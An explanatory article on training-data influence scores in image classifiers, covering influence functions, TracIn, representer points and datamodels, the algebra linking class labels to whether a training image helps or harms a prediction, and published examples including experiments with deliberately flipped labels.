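# Class labels of the most influential training examples in image classifiers

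## What it means for a training image to help or harm a prediction

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship or frog. It learns from thousands or millions of training images, each labeled with the right class. An algorithm adjusts the program's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs fit the labels. Every later prediction therefore depends on the training images, though not on all of them equally. For any one test image, some training images help by making the right answer more likely, and others harm by making it less likely. If the test image shows a cat, the natural guess is that training images of cats help and those of dogs harm. Researchers can check this guess with several methods that score each training image's effect. The results bear on how a classifier applies what it learned from its training images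 to new ones.

### The classifier and its loss

For each image the classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on a given label, measures how badly the probabilities fit that label. For the right class, the loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 90% and about 2.3 at 10%. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

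Most of the scores need the gradient, and some also need the Hessian. The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Training lowers the loss by taking small steps against the gradient. The gradient's overall size, called the gradient norm, is large for images that the model fits badly and close to zero for images that it fits well. The Hessian is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. A small shift of the parameters raises the training loss a lot where the curvature is strong, but even a large shift barely changes it where the loss is flat.

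### Taking one image away

The most direct test of a training image is to delete it, train again and compare the loss on the test image. Write z for the training image, t for the test image and L for the loss:

influence of z on t = L(t) after training without z − L(t) after training with z

A positive value means that the loss on the test image rose when the training image was removed, so the training image helped, and a negative value means that it did harm. Statisticians call this the leave-one-out effect. It is measured for one training image and one test image at a time, so the same training image can help one test image and harm another. The effect is usually tiny, because one image among a million seldom changes much, and it need not change any prediction.

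Ranking a million training images this way would take a million extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid the retraining with a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s. They change the weight of z in the training objective by a small amount ε and calculate how the best parameters shift. (With n training images, deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n.) At the best parameters, the gradient of the whole objective is zero. Extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z) to that gradient, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. For small ε, they shift by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of weight, where H is the curvature (Hessian) of the objective. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the change in the test loss per unit of weight.

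In Koh and Liang's version the result carries a minus sign, because they track what happens to the test loss when z gains weight, and a helpful image then gets a negative number. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, drop the minus sign so that helpful images score above zero:

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

From here on, a positive score means that a training image is helpful, even where the original paper uses the opposite sign. Dividing the score by n gives the estimated rise in test loss if z were deleted.

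The factor ∇L(z) is the training image's pull on the parameters. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression with two classes, this pull is weighted by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. A training image has a weight of 0.01 if the model assigns 99% probability to the correct class, and a weight of 0.6, sixty times as much, if the model assigns it only 40%. Outliers and mislabelled images can therefore dominate a ranking even if they have little to do with the test image.

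The factor ∇L(t) measures how sensitive the loss on the test image is to changes in each parameter. It is the same for every training image in the ranking. Even a strong pull from a training image adds nothing to its influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that does not change the test loss.

H⁻¹ is the least intuitive part. Mucsányi and colleagues explain it by rotating both gradients onto the axes of the curvature. They then multiply the two gradients axis by axis, divide each product by the curvature along that axis, and add the results, so the flattest axes get the most weight. Koh and Liang describe the same factor as the resistance of the other training images to the removal of z. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on those images, removing z moves the parameters little in that direction.

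The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and on handwritten digits Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Deep networks do not meet them, so practitioners add a small constant to the Hessian, or compute the score for the last layer only and treat the earlier layers as fixed. Researchers still dispute how stable the resulting scores are.

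### Other families of score

Leaving out the Hessian gives the gradient dot product, ∇L(t)·∇L(z), which is positive when a training step on z would also lower the loss on t. Dividing it by both gradient norms gives the gradient cosine. The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, so a badly fitted image's long gradient does not raise its score. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares the dot product and the cosine with the influence function and with relative influence, which also divides by length, but after the Hessian has reweighted the directions.

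*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that takes the gradient dot product at several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), multiplies each by the step size at that point and sums the results. The total approximates how much the test loss fell over the training steps that used z, which is different from the leave-one-out effect. For example, deleting one of two identical photographs changes almost nothing, because the model still trains on the other, but TracIn assigns influence to both.

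Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, split the class scores of a test image into a sum over the training images. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two images in the last hidden layer by a weight that depends on the training image's loss. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, the sum explains the score of the predicted class, not the loss, so the signs have to be reversed for a misclassified test image, because training images that raised the wrong class's score did harm.

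The datamodels method of Ilyas and colleagues (2022) estimates influence by retraining. It trains many models on random subsets of the training set, records each model's performance on one test image, and fits a linear formula that predicts that performance from which training images were in the subset. Each training image's coefficient is its influence score. The method needs no gradients or assumptions about curvature, but it takes a lot of compute, and it describes the typical model that a training recipe produces, which may behave differently from the particular model being studied.

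### Four combinations of effect and label

These scores measure whether a training image helps or harms a prediction, not whether its label matches that of the test image. Helpful and harmful images can each have the same label as the test image or a different one, which makes four combinations. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) name each combination in *AIDE*, a method for choosing which training examples to show a user.

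| Name in AIDE | Label of the training image | Effect on the test image |
|---|---|---|
| Support | same | helpful |
| Support by contrast | different | helpful |
| Oppose | different | harmful |
| Oppose by contrast | same | harmful |

Most people expect the combinations support and oppose. In an example of support, Pruthi and colleagues found mostly cats among the most helpful images for a correctly classified cat from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In an example of oppose, castles were harmful to a photograph of a church from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. A castle resembles a church but has a different label, so training on it makes the model more likely to put church-like pictures in the wrong class.

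In Koh and Liang's experiment with dogs and fish, some of the most helpful training images for a fish were dogs that the model represented very differently from the fish. Training on such a dog moves the boundary between the classes so that similar pictures fall on the dog side, which leaves a fish that lies in the opposite direction further inside the fish side. In oppose by contrast, a training image harms the prediction for a very different image of the same class. Koh and Liang show an oddly drawn 7 that harms the classification of another 7. The model represents the two so differently that learning the odd one makes the other less likely to be classified as a 7.

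AIDE's names come from problems with two classes, the only kind on which Nematov and colleagues tested the method. With ten or a thousand classes, "different label" includes both classes that are easily confused with the image's own and classes that are irrelevant to it. For an image of a church, the name doesn't distinguish a castle from broccoli.

### Why the label does not fix the sign

Leave-one-out influence compares two losses on the test image. The training label affects the comparison because it shapes the gradient of the training example, but the definition doesn't guarantee a positive score when the two labels are equal. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression with labels +1 and −1, the score is the product of the two labels times xₜᵀH⁻¹x, apart from factors that are always positive. Here xₜ and x are the pixel values of the test and training images. When the labels are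 equal, their product is positive, so the sign of the score depends on xₜᵀH⁻¹x.

Without H⁻¹, the second part would be an ordinary product of pixel values. Brightness is never negative, so the product couldn't be either, and no image with the same label could do harm and none with a different label could help. Koh and Liang plotted this simplified score for a model that tells 1s from 7s, and it wrongly split the training images into helpful and harmful entirely by label. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

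A made-up example with two pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the two pixels are nearly always bright or dark together, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. The curvature is then 1.9 along the axis where both pixels brighten together and only 0.1 along the axis where one brightens as the other darkens. Let the test image have brightness (2, 1) and a training image with the same label have brightness (1, 2). Their plain dot product is 4, which suggests that the training image is helpful. Along the shared axis the two images agree and contribute 4.5/1.9, or about 2.4. Along the other axis they disagree and contribute −0.5/0.1, or −5. The total is about −2.6, so the training image is harmful. The rest of the training set already fixes how the model uses overall brightness, so this image mostly affects how the model uses the difference between the pixels, and it shifts that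 in the wrong direction for the test image.

### Counting matches

The definition does not require an influential image to share the test image's label, so how often it does has to be measured. The simplest measure is the label-match rate, the share of test images whose highest-scoring training image has the same label. Hanawa and colleagues introduced this as the identical class test, a minimum requirement for explanations that users will accept, on the grounds that "this is a cat because that similar picture was a dog" sounds like nonsense. The test does not measure whether the scores are accurate, since a dog image that really does lower the loss on a fish image counts as a failure.

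A match rate is hard to interpret without its chance level. A training image drawn at random has the test image's class with a probability equal to that class's share of the training set. With balanced classes, this is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. A match rate of 60% is therefore barely above chance when the two classes are dogs and fish, but 600 times chance on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A rate near chance doesn't prove that a ranking is random. If the same outlier ranked first for every image in a balanced ten-class test set, the match rate would be 10%, which equals chance.

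The count also depends on whether one uses the test image's true label or the label the model predicted. Nematov and colleagues define "same label" by the prediction in one passage and by the test image's own label in another. The choice matters only when the model is wrong, and then it affects both the loss used to compute the scores and the comparison of labels. Nematov and colleagues prove that, with two classes, switching the label in the loss reverses the sign of every training image's score and multiplies all the scores by a common factor. If the model calls a fish a dog with 90% confidence, each score computed for "fish" is −9 times the score computed for "dog", so the ranking reverses and the most helpful image becomes the most harmful.

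Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label both to compute the loss and to check whether a training image's class matches. Pruthi and colleagues compute the loss on the true label, and for a misclassified automobile, the most helpful training images were automobiles. Those images would count as mismatches if compared with the predicted label, even though they match the label used to compute the loss. The choice of label matters only for misclassified test images. The CIFAR-10 network of Pruthi and colleagues classifies 93.4% of test images correctly, so the choice can change its match rate by at most 6.6 percentage points. Their ImageNet network classifies 73% correctly, so the choice could change its match rate by up to 27 points.

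## Why the label enters the influence score: the algebra of the last layer

The label-match rate measures how often two labels agree but doesn't explain why they should. The reason is easiest to see in the last layer of the classifier, which turns the features (the activations of the last hidden layer) into class scores. For that layer, the gradient dot product is exactly the product of two numbers. The first compares the model's errors on the two images and depends on their labels, while the second compares the images' features and doesn't include the labels.

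### Errors times features

Let h be the feature vector of the test image and W the weights of the last layer, with one row per class. The class scores, also called logits, are Wh. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. As a class's score rises, the cross-entropy loss changes at a rate equal to that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label. The vector of these rates is the residual r. For example, if the model gives an image labeled cat probabilities of 60% for cat, 5% for dog and 35% for deer, the residual is (−0.4, 0.05, 0.35).

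Each class score is the product of one row of W with h, so the gradient for row c is r_c·h, where r_c is the residual's entry for class c. The whole gradient is a table whose entry in row c and column j is r_c·h_j. Let r′ and h′ be the residual and features of the training image. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding everything up gives

∇L(t)·∇L(z) = Σ_c Σ_j (r_c·h_j)(r′_c·h′_j) = (r·r′)(h·h′)

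Hanawa and colleagues derive this factorization for a softmax model applied directly to the inputs. The same steps hold for the last layer of a deep network, with features in place of inputs. Pruthi and colleagues use the factorization to save computation on ImageNet, since it replaces a dot product over all the layer's weights with two short ones. If the layer also has biases (constants added to the class scores), their gradient is r, and the score becomes (r·r′)(h·h′ + 1).

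Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, offer a way to understand why the formula contains the residual and not the label alone. To a first approximation, deleting a training example has the same effect as replacing its label with the model's own prediction for it. For a well-fitted image, the prediction is already close to the label, so the replacement changes almost nothing.

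### Equal and different labels

In every residual, the entry for the label is negative or zero, all other entries are positive or zero, and the entries add up to zero. If both images have the label cat, the product of their cat entries is (1 − p_cat)(1 − p′_cat), and every other class contributes a product of two probabilities. Since r·r′ is the sum of these products and none of them can be negative, r·r′ cannot be negative.

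Many image classifiers compute their features with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then h·h′ cannot be negative either. On this score, a training image with the same label as the test image can therefore never be harmful. At worst it scores zero. (The relevant label of the test image is the one used to compute its loss.)

For a test cat and a training dog, the residual factor is

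r·r′ = −(1 − p_cat)·p′_cat − p_dog·(1 − p′_dog) + Σ p_c·p′_c over all other classes c

The two negative terms grow in magnitude when the model misclassifies the dog as a cat or the cat as a dog. The positive sum grows when the model misclassifies both images as the same third class.

Suppose the model spreads its error on each image evenly over the wrong classes. If there are C classes and the total errors on the two images are e and e′, the residual factor is ee′·C/(C − 1) when the labels match and −ee′·C/(C − 1)² when they differ. For equally similar features, same-label influence is therefore C − 1 times as strong as different-label influence and has the opposite sign.

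| Number of classes | Same-label strength relative to different-label | Angle between residuals with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° |
| 3 | 2 | 120° |
| 10 | 9 | 96° |
| 1,000 | 999 | 90.1° |

In a balanced training set with C classes, there are C − 1 times as many different-label images as same-label images. If all images had equal features and errors, the combined harm from the different-label images would exactly cancel the combined help from the same-label images. One same-label image would still have far more influence than any single image from another class.

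A model's errors are seldom spread evenly across the wrong classes. If the model confuses cats only with dogs and dogs only with cats, the residual factor is 2ee′ between two cats and −2ee′ between a cat and a dog, however many classes there are. A training image of a dog can then harm the prediction for a cat image as strongly as another cat image helps it. The score is zero between a cat and a ship, which the model confuses with neither cats nor dogs.

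### A dog that helps a cat

The positive sum can also outweigh the two negative terms. Take three classes, cat, dog and deer, and a test image of a cat with predicted probabilities (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), so deer is its main rival. To isolate the role of the residuals, let all images have the same features, scaled so that h·h′ = 1.

| Training image | Probabilities (cat, dog, deer) | Residual | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Change in the cat score |
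|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, confused with deer | 0.05, 0.6, 0.35 | 0.05, −0.4, 0.35 | +0.0825 | +0.29 | −0.05 |
| Cat, well fitted | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.06 | +0.92 | +0.10 |
| Cat, confused with deer | 0.6, 0.05, 0.35 | −0.4, 0.05, 0.35 | +0.285 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Deer, confused with cat | 0.35, 0.05, 0.6 | 0.35, 0.05, −0.4 | −0.2775 | −0.97 | −0.35 |

Training on the dog improves the model's prediction for the test cat more than training on the well-fitted cat does. A training step on the dog raises the dog score and lowers the deer score, because the model had mistaken the dog for a deer. The test cat has the same features, so its deer score falls too. With a step of size 1, the model's probability that the test cat is a cat rises from 60% to 64%, while the probability of deer drops from 35% to 28% and that of dog rises from 5% to only 8%.

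The dog outranks the well-fitted cat, but not a cat with an error as large as its own. A training cat that the model also half mistakes for a deer would score +0.285, more than three times the dog's score. A different-label image can therefore rank first only if the same-label images with similar features have small errors. This becomes more likely as the model fits its training set better, as long as a few badly fitted images remain.

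The gradient cosine removes this advantage of badly fitted images. It equals the cosine between the residuals times the cosine between the features. When two images share a label, the residual cosine is at least 0.5, because the label's entry accounts for at least half of each residual's squared length. When their labels differ, it is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if all the error on both images falls on the same third class. Among images with equally similar features, the gradient cosine therefore never ranks a different-label image above a same-label one. This helps explain why it does so well in the label tests of Hanawa and colleagues.

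With only two classes, a dog image can't help the model classify a cat image through a third class that the model confuses with both. The residual is (−e, e) for one label and (e, −e) for the other, so r·r′ is 2ee′ for equal labels and −2ee′ for different ones. If the features are non-negative, the labels alone determine the sign of the gradient dot product. In Koh and Liang's two-class experiment, some dog images helped the model classify a fish. Their positive scores must therefore come from the feature factor, which includes the inverse Hessian in the influence function.

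With two classes, the residual cosine is also exactly 1 for every same-label pair, so it cannot distinguish one same-label image from another, and their ranking depends on the features. As a result, when Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes into two groups, the residual cosine alone did about as well as chance at finding training images of the same original class as the test image.

### Loss or class score

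Some methods measure influence on the score of one class instead of on the test image's loss, the measure used so far, and this can reverse the sign of an image's influence. A training step changes the test image's cat score by −r′_cat·(h·h′) per unit of step size, shown in the last column of the table. The dog image lowers the cat score by 0.05, so it is harmful by this measure. It still lowers the loss, because it lowers the deer score by more and the loss depends on the cat score relative to the scores of the other classes.

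On the class score, the label decides the sign even with many classes. The entry r′_cat is negative only for images with the label cat, so with non-negative features cats can only raise the cat score and all other images can only lower it. This applies directly to representer points. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

cat score = Σ −r′_cat·(h·h′)/(2λn), summed over all n training images

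The result holds if training penalizes the squared weights of the last layer, with strength λ, and has reached a point where the gradient for that layer is zero. Training images with positive terms are called excitatory, and those with negative terms inhibitory. With ReLU features, any training image that ranks first with a positive score must have the label of the class whose score is being explained. A high label-match rate for such a method therefore follows from how it defines influence and gives little information about the network.

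The guarantee does not hold in their variant for networks trained without the penalty. There they refit the last layer to reproduce the original network's probabilities, which they use in place of the labels. The residual is then the difference between two sets of probabilities, so it can be positive or negative for any class. On CIFAR-10, the refitted layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original outputs.

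Other measures behave more like the loss. The log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), has gradient −r/(1 − p), so it gives training images the same signs and ranking as the loss does. *TRAK* (2023), a method that approximates a network by logistic regression, takes gradients of a model output and keeps one minus the correct-class probability as a separate factor. A training image's score therefore still depends on the size of the error on that image.

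### How the inverse Hessian makes a same-label image harmful

With two classes, the inverse Hessian leaves the sign of the residual factor alone but can make the feature factor negative, as in the earlier two-pixel example. To see when this happens in general, include the bias and leave out any penalty on the weights. The feature factor is then proportional to

1 + (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector of the training images and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how they vary together. Both give more weight to images the model is unsure about. The formula now compares how the features deviate from the average, rather than the features themselves.

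Suppose there is only one feature, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The test image has the value 7, and a training image with the same label has the value 3. Without the inverse Hessian, the feature factor including the bias is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, so the training image helps. With the inverse Hessian, the factor is proportional to 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the same image does harm. As with the two pixels, this image mainly affects what the rest of the training set leaves undetermined, which here is how the prediction changes as the feature moves away from 5. A negative feature factor can also make an image with a different label helpful, because the residual factor is then negative too and their product is positive.

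With more than two classes, the curvature depends jointly on which classes the model confuses and on the features of the images it confuses. The score then generally no longer splits into one number for residuals and one for features. However, the residual of the training image keeps its role. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that the influence of a training image on a test prediction, inverse Hessian included, equals

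(1 − p′_label)·J_label − Σ p′_k·J_k over all other classes k

J_k measures how much the test prediction would change if the training image's target for class k rose slightly. The identity covers all layers of a network, provided training has reached a point with zero gradient and an invertible Hessian. The label determines which J gets the positive weight, but each J can have either sign, so the label alone no longer fixes the sign of the result.

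### Scores within and between classes

In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) compared influence within and between classes in trained models. Their real datasets contain text and program code, not images. They trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews, sentence pairs and named entities, and its counterpart for code, CodeBERT, to recognise when pieces of code do the same thing. They also trained a small network on a toy problem with two inputs and three classes.

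The gradient dot product was almost always positive for pairs of correctly labelled examples from the same class, but roughly normally distributed with a sharp peak at zero for pairs from different classes. An example from another class usually had no noticeable effect, and otherwise was about equally likely to help or harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that influence scores are reliable within a class and mostly noise between classes.

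The result within classes fits the factorisation, but the result between classes probably carries over poorly to images. The distribution in the main text is for film reviews, which have only two classes, positive and negative. The residual factor between classes is then always negative, so about half of the feature products must have been negative too. This is possible because BERT's features can take either sign. ReLU features are never negative, so an image classifier with two classes and ReLU features would have no positive last-layer scores between classes.

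In the toy problem, gradients from different classes were almost perpendicular. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by showing that the dot product tends to zero as the model becomes more confident, but this also happens if the gradients get shorter, whatever the angle between them. Their calculation spreads the errors evenly, and for three classes this puts the residuals of different classes at 120° to each other at every level of confidence. The near-perpendicular gradients must therefore come from uneven errors or from the features, which can change a great deal during training as they gather around the average of their class. With a thousand classes, evenly spread errors alone would make the residuals almost perpendicular.

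They also found that mislabelled examples had long gradients, pointing opposite to those of correctly labelled examples from their true class. A version of the cat example shows why. Suppose that a training cat is labelled dog, but the model still gives it probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for cat, dog and deer. Its residual is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05). Suppose also that there is one correctly labelled image of each class, and that the model gives 90% to the correct label and splits the rest evenly. If all the images have equal features, the mislabelled cat scores −0.135 on the cat, +0.1425 on the dog and −0.0075 on the deer. These scores average zero, so a score averaged over all classes would miss the error.

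Nguyen and colleagues therefore detect wrong labels by averaging an example's influence separately over clean examples of each class and using the lowest average. For every score except the gradient cosine, this was more accurate and less variable than averaging over all classes when tested on sentence pairs with 20% of the labels changed at random.

### Do same-label scores stay large?

In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, if the model gives the right class of both examples a probability of α and spreads the rest evenly, the residual factor for equal labels is C(1 − α)²/(C − 1). When α rises from 90% to 99%, this factor becomes a hundred times smaller, and so does the factor for different labels. This contradicts their further claim that the score between two same-label examples "remains large when the model becomes more confident", while the score between different labels quickly shrinks.

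Only the ratio between the two stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues put it at about C, but it is exactly C − 1, and the difference matters when there are few classes. For the two-class film reviews the ratio is 1, so confidence gives same-label pairs no advantage in the residual factor, and their larger scores must come from the features. If the features grow during training, they could offset some of the decline, but that would be a separate effect that the residual formula does not predict.

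The inverse Hessian slows the decline, because the curvature of the loss also falls as the errors shrink. If practitioners add a constant to the Hessian to stabilise it, this compensation stops once the curvature is much smaller than the constant.

Geertsema and Geertsema provide evidence on how small residuals affect influence in an image classifier. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST until it typically gave the correct class of a training image a probability of 92% to 93%. Then they shifted between 1% and 30% of one training image's label to a random wrong class, retrained from the fitted parameters, and recorded how the scores of the predicted classes changed on test images. They made 20 such label changes in each of five runs. The changes predicted by influence varied only about a tenth as much as the real ones, while those predicted by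 J, which leaves out the residual, varied almost exactly as much.

An image can have an influence score close to zero because the model fits it well, even though relabelling it would change other predictions considerably. A low score is therefore not evidence that changing the image's label would have little effect on the model. This does not show that influence scores mispredict the effect of deleting an image, which is a separate question, as Geertsema and Geertsema also say.

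### What the lower layers add

The factorisation treats the features as fixed, but training also changes the layers that produce them. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) write the general score as a loss term for the training example, a similarity between the two examples, and a loss term for the test example. In the last layer, the similarity is the same number, h·h′, for every class. In lower layers, it is a table with one entry for each pair of classes, because changing one feature moves several class scores at once.

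A training image can harm the prediction for another image with the same label through a lower layer, even if all features are positive and the score leaves out the Hessian. Suppose that one feature has a weight of 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for deer, and that the model partly mistakes one cat for a dog and another cat for a deer. A training step on the first cat changes the layer below so that the feature decreases, which lowers the dog score more than the cat score. A step on the second cat increases the feature, which raises the cat score more than the deer score. Training on either cat therefore helps the prediction for the other through the last layer but harms it through the layer below. The total effect depends on how similar the two cats' activations are in each layer.

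Yeh, Taly and colleagues compared the gradients of different test examples at each layer of a small convolutional network that classified news articles. The average cosine between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so the last layer distinguished individual examples less well. When they removed the training examples ranked most harmful using the first layer and retrained the network, the predicted value for the correct class rose, as it should. When they used the last layer's ranking instead, it fell. They tested only text, and *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the preference for early layers even in language models.

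Memorised examples, whose labels a network learns individually instead of from a general pattern, also give little reason to single out the last layer. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that no single layer, including the last, stood out as receiving more influence from memorised examples than from typical ones.

An experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, suggests how much a last-layer calculation can miss. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained a ResNet-50 network on the full training set and froze its features. They then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared them with full networks trained on random subsets of the same size. They counted an image as memorised if including it in training raised the chance of classifying it correctly by more than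 25 percentage points. The full networks memorised 18,099 training images, but the new last layers memorised only 38.

The frozen features came from a network that had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training did not remove its effect on the features. Feldman and Zhang infer that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which place unusual images close to others of their class. The new last layers still produced 457 pairs in which a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 15 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang saw no visual similarity between the images in most of these pairs.

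## Inspected examples: which images appear at the top and bottom of the ranking

Under the algebra, a dog image can help the prediction for a cat and, with the inverse Hessian, a cat image can harm the prediction for another cat. The algebra does not determine which images rank highest in a trained network. To find out, most researchers start by picking a few test images and displaying the training images with the highest and lowest scores for each.

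### Dogs and fish under two models

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on the same 1,800 ImageNet photographs, 900 of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a pre-trained deep network of which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new image from the training labels, weighted by each training image's similarity to it. The SVM measured similarity with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between two images' pixel values, equalling 1 for identical images and falling towards 0 as the distance grows.

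For a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly, they plotted the influence of every training image against its pixel distance from the test image. In the SVM, influence fell to almost nothing as distance grew. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and nearby dogs mostly hurt it. The SVM's similarity measure is never negative, so the labels largely determine the sign of an image's influence, as with the gradient dot product and ReLU features.

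In the Inception network, influence depended far less on pixel distance than in the SVM. Some fish and some dogs had positive influence while others of each class had negative influence, and some dogs were among the most helpful images. The two most helpful images had the same distinctive clownfish markings as the test image, whereas the SVM's top two resembled it only superficially.

Both models learned from the same photographs and gave the same correct answer, so the training data alone cannot determine how labels relate to influence. The rule that images with the same label help and images with a different label harm describes the SVM well and the Inception network poorly. However, the evidence comes from a single test image in a task with only two classes, where every dog image helps determine the one boundary that matters for the fish. That would not be true of every image in a thousand-class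 problem.

### Cats, cars and chameleons

The displays look more orderly with ten classes. Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn, influence functions and representer points to rank CIFAR-10 training images for the correctly classified cat and the misclassified automobile mentioned earlier, and showed the five most helpful and five most harmful images from each method. For the cat, all three methods returned mostly cats as helpful and mostly dogs as harmful, and TracIn selected the most consistent types of cat and dog.

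The display for a misclassified image is easy to misread because the most helpful training images are those that pushed the network towards the correct label, not the one it predicted. For the misclassified automobile, TracIn's most helpful images were automobiles of a similar type. Readers have to search the harmful images for the cause of the error.

On ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues showed three helpful and three harmful training images for each of five test photographs. The helpful images mostly had the same label as the test image. The harmful images were French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier, and loupes and spotlights for a wheel. For a chameleon, they included an agama (a related lizard) but also broccoli and jackfruit. The network misclassified only one of the five photographs, labelling a microphone as a band-aid. The most helpful training images for that photograph showed microphones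 of a different style, and Pruthi and colleagues suggest that more training images like the test image might correct the error.

Two choices limited which images these ImageNet displays could contain. The scores covered only the last layer of a ResNet-50, whose ReLU features prevent images with the same label from being scored as harmful, except through small errors from compressing the gradients. Pruthi and colleagues also removed every training image that the network misclassified, because such images have long gradients and rank high or low for many test images. This filter probably removed most of the wrongly labelled images too. That left correctly classified images of other classes as the harmful examples, so it is unsurprising that most of them were lookalikes.

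For handwritten digits, TracIn was applied to all layers of a smaller network, and both the helpful and the harmful digits it found looked like the test digit, almost pixel by pixel. The representer point method also found similar-looking helpful digits, but some of its harmful ones, such as a 5 and several 8s for a misclassified 6, looked little like the test digit.

Newer methods give similar results. *f-INE* (2025), which introduces a way to estimate influence that accounts for randomness in training, reports that the highest scores consistently went to images that resembled the test image and shared its class. The lowest scores typically went to images that resembled the test image but belonged to other classes.

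### Digits, clothes, flowers and food

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) inspects rankings for four datasets and three kinds of network. It uses a small convolutional network for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. It uses a ResNet-50 for images of 102 kinds of flower and a vision transformer for images of 101 dishes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

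| Test image | Most helpful images | Most harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | Well-formed 0s, occasionally 6s | 5s and malformed 0s |
| T-shirt | Similar T-shirts | Clothes with other outlines or necklines |
| Colt's foot (a yellow flower) | Flowers of similar colour and structure | Common dandelion, clematis |
| Samosa | Golden-brown, triangular samosas | Gyoza, apple pie |

The flowers and dishes fit the pattern from ImageNet, but the digits add two exceptions. Malformed 0s harmed the prediction for another 0, and some 6s helped it despite their different label.

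Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the helpful 6s to visual similarity, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a dandelion also resembles a colt's foot and its influence was harmful. Similarity makes an influence stronger but doesn't make it positive, so something else must reverse the usual sign for a 6 to help a 0. The network might partly misclassify both digits as the same third digit, as it did when it confused the dog and cat with deer, or the inverse Hessian might turn the comparison of their features negative. The display does not show which happened.

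### Labels flipped on purpose

In these displays, the researchers had to judge by eye whether a harmful image had the wrong label. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them themselves. They kept only the 11,791 MNIST training images of 4s and 9s, and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. Then they trained a network with three convolutional layers and computed influence scores, approximating the Hessian by its diagonal.

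For one misclassified test digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels, and all ten of the most helpful were correctly labelled 9s. The test digit must have been a 9 that the network classified as a 4. As usual, the helpful images' training labels matched the test digit's true label and the harmful images' labels did not. But the ten most harmful images, all labelled 4, were all really 9s. Only about 1,190 of the 7,032 images labelled 4 (17%) were really 9s, so ten images drawn at random from that group would all be 9s only about once in 50 million draws.

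The result also holds beyond the one digit. Jørgensen and colleagues averaged each training image's influence over all misclassified test images and counted those whose average harm exceeded 0.5. Almost 90% of the flipped images exceeded it, compared with 0.40% of the others, so about 96% of the images above 0.5 had wrong labels. However, the conditions were favourable because relabelling 9s as 4s makes a network more likely to classify 9s as 4s. The misclassified test images were therefore probably mostly 9s, which a 9 labelled 4 harms most.

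Their second experiment used the CheXpert chest X-rays and a ResNet-18 trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and computed the scores from the last layer with its full Hessian. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. Jørgensen and colleagues still call the result significant, arguing that only 20% of the training samples were flipped and chance would produce fewer.

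Ten scans are too few to support this. Only positive scans had their labels flipped, and 20% of them did. If half the scans were positive, 10% of all scans had flipped labels, and a random ten would include three or more of them 7% of the time. The chance is higher if the test scan was an effusion that the network missed, because the scans that harm its prediction would then mostly have negative labels. Flipped scans make up 17% of the scans with negative labels, so a random ten of those would include three or more flipped scans about 22% of the time.

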